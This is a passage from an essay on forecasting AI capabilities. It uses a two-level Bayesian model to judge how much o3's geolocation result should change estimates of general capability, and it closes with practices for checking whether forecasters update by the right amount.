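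A reader of the essay objected that nobody has well-defined probabilities for all their future beliefs, and that people can refuse strange bets. The reader also thought the argument didn't need to involve the future, because people base predictions about their later beliefs on reasons they have now and might as well consider those reasons directly.

People often have reasons to change their beliefs that they haven't taken into account. In April 2023, researchers published a paper in which 25 AI agents in a simulated village organised a Valentine's Day party. After seeing it, Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. Asking "how would I react if I saw this?" about an expected result is one way to notice such reasons before it arrives.

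Some probabilities are also too rough for the rule to apply. Carlsmith imagines someone who is asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. Under the 1-in-x limit, they should have expected almost certainly never to make such a change, but it shows only that they hadn't thought hard about the question. For the same reason, he advises saying "oops" and changing a mistaken estimate rather than keeping it for the sake of consistency.

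The rule forbids beliefs from moving in predictable directions, but *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* points out that people's political views often move this way as they sort into ideological groups. The rule is therefore a standard for judging forecasts but a poor description of how people form them.

### Dividing a surprise between the model and the task

The rule doesn't tell a forecaster how much one result on one task says about general capability. For that we need a model with two levels. Let every quantity be a departure from what the forecaster expected, in units where one unit raises a score from 50% to 73%. Then

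task score = b × g + r.

Here g is the amount by which the AI model's general capability exceeds the forecaster's estimate, b is how strongly the task depends on general capability, and r is the task residual. Before seeing the result, the forecaster is uncertain about g with variance T and about r with variance S. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so S = 4 means that the residual is typically about two units.) If g and r are independent and normally distributed, a result d above expectation should raise the estimate of g by

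d × bT / (b²T + S).

The denominator is the total variance of the result, and b²T is the part that comes from general capability. When b = 1, general capability accounts for T / (T + S) of the surprise, and the residual accounts for the rest.

Suppose a result is two units above expectation and b = 1. If T and S are both 1, the estimate of g rises by 2 × 1/2 = 1. If T is 1 and S is 4, it rises by 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The variances here and the probabilities in the rest of the section are illustrative.

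The rise in g carries over to every other task, multiplied by that task's b. The expected score on an unrelated task with b = 1 would rise from 50% to 73% in the first case and to 60% in the second. A related task may move further because the two residuals share causes. With S = 4 for both tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between their residuals, the expected score on the related task rises by 1.2 units, to 77%. A forecaster impressed by o3's geolocation should therefore have raised expectations more for other visual tasks than for programming.

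T is the uncertainty that remains after all the other evidence, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI had published o3's scores on a range of benchmarks before anyone asked it about a beach. If a forecaster starts with variance T and then sees n scores on other tasks, each with b = 1 and independent residuals of variance S, the remaining variance is

TS / (S + nT).

The table shows how much a later surprise of two units should raise g, with T = 1 at the start.

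| Other scores already seen | Rise in g if S = 1 | Rise in g if S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With ten scores already known, the size of the residuals hardly affects how far to update on a new result, because smaller residuals make the earlier ten scores more informative as well as the new one.

#### When the result is the best of many

The formula assumes that the forecaster chose the task before seeing the result, but people mostly hear about a model's most unusual results.

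Consider N tasks with independent residuals and S = T = 1. Even if general capability is exactly as expected, the best of ten results will on average be 1.5 units above expectation, and the best of a hundred 2.5 units. The forecaster should compare the reported result with these figures instead of with zero. The best result also varies less than an ordinary one, which changes the denominator. For a reported result of two units, the approximate updates are:

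| Tasks tried | Average best result if g is as expected | Change in the estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | −0.4 |

The last figure is negative because the best of a hundred attempts should have been better than this result. In practice nobody knows N, and tasks with related residuals count as fewer separate tasks. But a forecaster should set N well above one if they would also have heard about o3 excelling at birdsong, furniture or handwriting.

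A fresh test removes only some of the selection bias. When Sean Goedecke tested o3 on his photographs, he corrected for people sharing its best guesses. But he chose geolocation because o3 was already famous for it, so his test didn't correct for people having picked that skill out of everything o3 can do.

#### When the size of the residual is unknown

A very large surprise also suggests that the task is peculiar. Suppose a forecaster with T = 1 gives even odds to S = 1 and S = 4. After a surprise of two units, the odds are still nearly even, and the estimate of g rises by about 0.7. After a surprise of four units, the probability of S = 4 is 87%, because such a large surprise would be very rare if residuals were small. The estimate of g then rises by 0.95, only 40% more than it did after a surprise half as large.

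### Kang's and Alexander's readings of o3

Daniel Kang thought that o3's geolocation shouldn't change anyone's view of AI very much, while Alexander was inclined to see it as important evidence. If T = 1 and the surprise is two units, we can describe their disagreement as one about S.

| S | Rise in g | Share of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 20% |
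| 9 | 0.2 | 10% |

Alexander is right if S is about 1 or less, so that at least half of the surprise is attributed to general capability. Kang is right only if S is about 9 or more, which means that the typical residual is at least about three times the forecaster's uncertainty about general capability. If S is between these values, o3's result justifies a modest update, smaller than Alexander's and larger than Kang's.

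The share of the surprise that should go to general capability depends only on the ratio of S to T. On Zhu's text benchmarks, the average of a model's other scores left 23% of the variation unexplained, so S is about 0.3 times T if T is the whole spread between models. That supports Alexander's view. But people already knew in April 2025 that o3 was among the best models available, so T should be smaller than the whole spread. If T was a tenth as large and S stayed the same, only a quarter of the surprise should have gone to general capability. For photographs the share is probably even lower, because Epoch AI's index predicts geolocation scores badly.

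Kang's argument is more specific than the claim that S is large. He thinks OpenAI trained o3 on the task, and that suspicion can shrink the update even when residuals are small. Suppose S and T are both 1 and such training would add two units to the score. A forecaster who gives even odds that it happened sees a result two units above what they would expect without it. Because the result matches what they would expect with the training, their probability that it happened rises to 73%. Their estimate of g should stay the same if o3 had the training and rise by 1 if it didn't, so the average rise is 0.27, compared with 1 for a forecaster who had ruled the training out.

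The reply that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well on DeepGuessr concerns d more than S. Anyone who knew how those models and o1 had performed would have expected roughly what o3 achieved, so for them d was close to zero and there was nothing to divide. The argument between Kang and Alexander matters to people who were surprised. They had misjudged how hard the task was for AI in general. Someone who discovers a mistake of two units about one task should suspect similar mistakes, in both directions, about tasks they have never checked. They should widen their intervals for those tasks before raising their estimate of o3.

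Alexander could reply that he wanted to estimate how much a far more intelligent system could do that people now think impossible, not o3's general capability. No benchmark measures this, so T is large however many scores a forecaster has seen, and the same surprise can reasonably move the estimate further. But b is also uncertain for a question so remote from the task, and a small b makes the update smaller. With T = 4 and S = 4, a surprise of two units raises the estimate of g by 1 if b is 1, but by only about 0.2 if b is 0.1.

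### A forecast made in March 2025

The two-level model can also show what a careful forecaster might have predicted before o3. In this example, the forecaster has not yet seen GeoBench and must predict, at the start of March 2025, whether a general-purpose model will match a professional GeoGuessr player within a year.

The forecasters first guess that the best general model is three units short of a professional. They have no scores, so they give the residual a variance of 4. If models didn't improve at all, the chance that the gap doesn't exist would be 7%.

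The forecaster then adds the general trend, expecting one unit of progress over the year with a variance of 0.25. This shrinks the expected gap to two units, raises the total variance to 4.25, and brings the probability to 17%.

The forecaster also considers PIGEON, an earlier specialised system that beat a leading professional in 2023. Its win showed that photographs contain enough information to perform at that level and that a neural network can extract it. The forecaster therefore judges the professional standard to be one unit closer than it had seemed and raises the probability to 31%.

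Finally, as Kang's argument implies, the task is easy to train on. The forecaster gives each of three leading developers a 25% chance of training a model on geolocation during the year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Training would add two units, which would put the model one unit above the standard and give it a 69% chance of success. Without training, the chance remains 31%, so the weighted average is 53%.

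| Information used | Probability | Surprisal if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| First guess, no progress | 7% | 3.9 bits |
| General trend | 17% | 2.6 bits |
| Specialised systems | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| Ease of training | 53% | 0.9 bits |

The trend was useful evidence, but it accounts for only part of the rise in probability. Any one of the three considerations, added alone to the first guess, would have raised the probability to between 16% and 21%. Together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects, because each moves the forecast closer to the steep part of the curve, where the same evidence changes the probability more. Since the table adds them one at a time, the last one looks more important than it is.

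The first two probabilities depend heavily on the residual variance. If it were 1 instead of 4, they would be 0.1% and 4%, while the last would hardly change, at 55%. A forecaster would therefore have needed a good estimate of this variance if they relied on the trend alone, but not if they had thought about the task itself.

All of this information was public in March 2025. By Carlsmith's limit, a forecaster at 7% should have seen at most a 13% chance of later moving to 53%. But the limit concerns new evidence, and a forecaster who had never put these facts together should change their estimate at once.

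Whether the forecast came true depends on how the question was worded. Astral Codex Ten notes that the result on GeoBench depends on whether the models are compared with professionals by median or mean score. o3's narrow win over Sam Patterson, which Willison reported, is weaker evidence, and Astral Codex Ten adds that a few other people who tried the same pictures beat o3's score. No model matched GeoGuessr's world finalists in the 2026 comparison. If the question had required matching the finalists, and that standard lay one unit higher, the final probability would have been 36% instead of 53%.

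GeoBench also shows that a better forecast would have taken little work. Every figure in the table depends on a guess of a three-unit gap, which could have been replaced with a measurement by testing a few existing models on a hundred photographs.

### Practices for forecasters

Forecasters can predict how many new tasks a model will pass without saying which ones. Someone else lists, say, 40 varied tasks that current models fail and keeps the list sealed until the next model comes out. The forecaster predicts how many of the 40 that model will pass. This tests their view of general progress without penalizing them for overlooking a particular task, such as geolocation.

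The range for that count should allow for shared errors. In the earlier example of forty tasks with independent 5% chances, the chance of no successes is 13% and the chance of five or more is 5%. Suppose instead that general progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and that each task has a 2% chance of success if it is slow and an 8% chance if it is fast. The expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of none rises to 24% and the chance of five or more to 11%.

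A forecast for a single named task needs a much wider interval than a forecast for an average. With the variances from the March forecast, the 95% interval is about ±4.0 units for one task and ±1.2 for the average of 40 tasks with independent residuals. If the expected score is 50%, the interval runs from 2% to 98% for the single task and from 24% to 76% for the average. The single-task interval is nearly useless, but a narrower one would be overconfident when no model has attempted the task. If a predecessor's score reduces the residual variance to 0.5, the single-task interval narrows to between 15% and 85%.

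Writing down in advance what each outcome would mean makes it harder to count only the successes. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* (2023) attempts this for Google's Gemini before its release. It predicts that Gemini will be about as good as GPT-4, and defines a surprise as an average difference of more than 10 percentage points across many benchmarks. A much better Gemini would be a reason to expect powerful AI slightly sooner, while a much worse one would be a reason to expect it slightly later and to conclude that OpenAI had a longer lead.

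The author also called the exercise suspicious, because it is hard to know in advance how an event should change one's mind, and a written commitment might make it harder to react well to unexpected events. A forecaster can reduce that risk by recording the reasons with the planned update and noting any later departure from it.

Downward surprises should be treated the same way as upward ones. On the photographs that Goedecke collected, GPT-5.5 scored 1.6 units below the rough curve used earlier. Anyone who raised their estimate of general capability by 1 for o3, using S = T = 1, would have to lower it by 0.8 for GPT-5.5. If that seems absurd because GPT-5.5's other scores are so much better than o3's, then o3's other scores should also have limited the update in April 2025.

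A forecaster with a long record can also check whether their updates are the right size. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that for someone who updates correctly, the average movement in belief equals the average reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and the uncertainty of a probability p is p × (1 − p). A question that starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, which falls to zero once the answer is known. If the answer arrives all at once, the movement is 0.81 in the one case in ten where the event happens and 0.01 in the other nine, which also averages 0.09.

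You can't identify a mistake from a single question, because even a good 10% forecast produces a movement of 0.81 when the event occurs. Over many resolved questions, movement well above the initial uncertainty suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news, and movement well below it suggests that they react too little. Someone who raised every forecast after o3's photographs went viral, then lowered them all when the excitement passed, would show too much movement.
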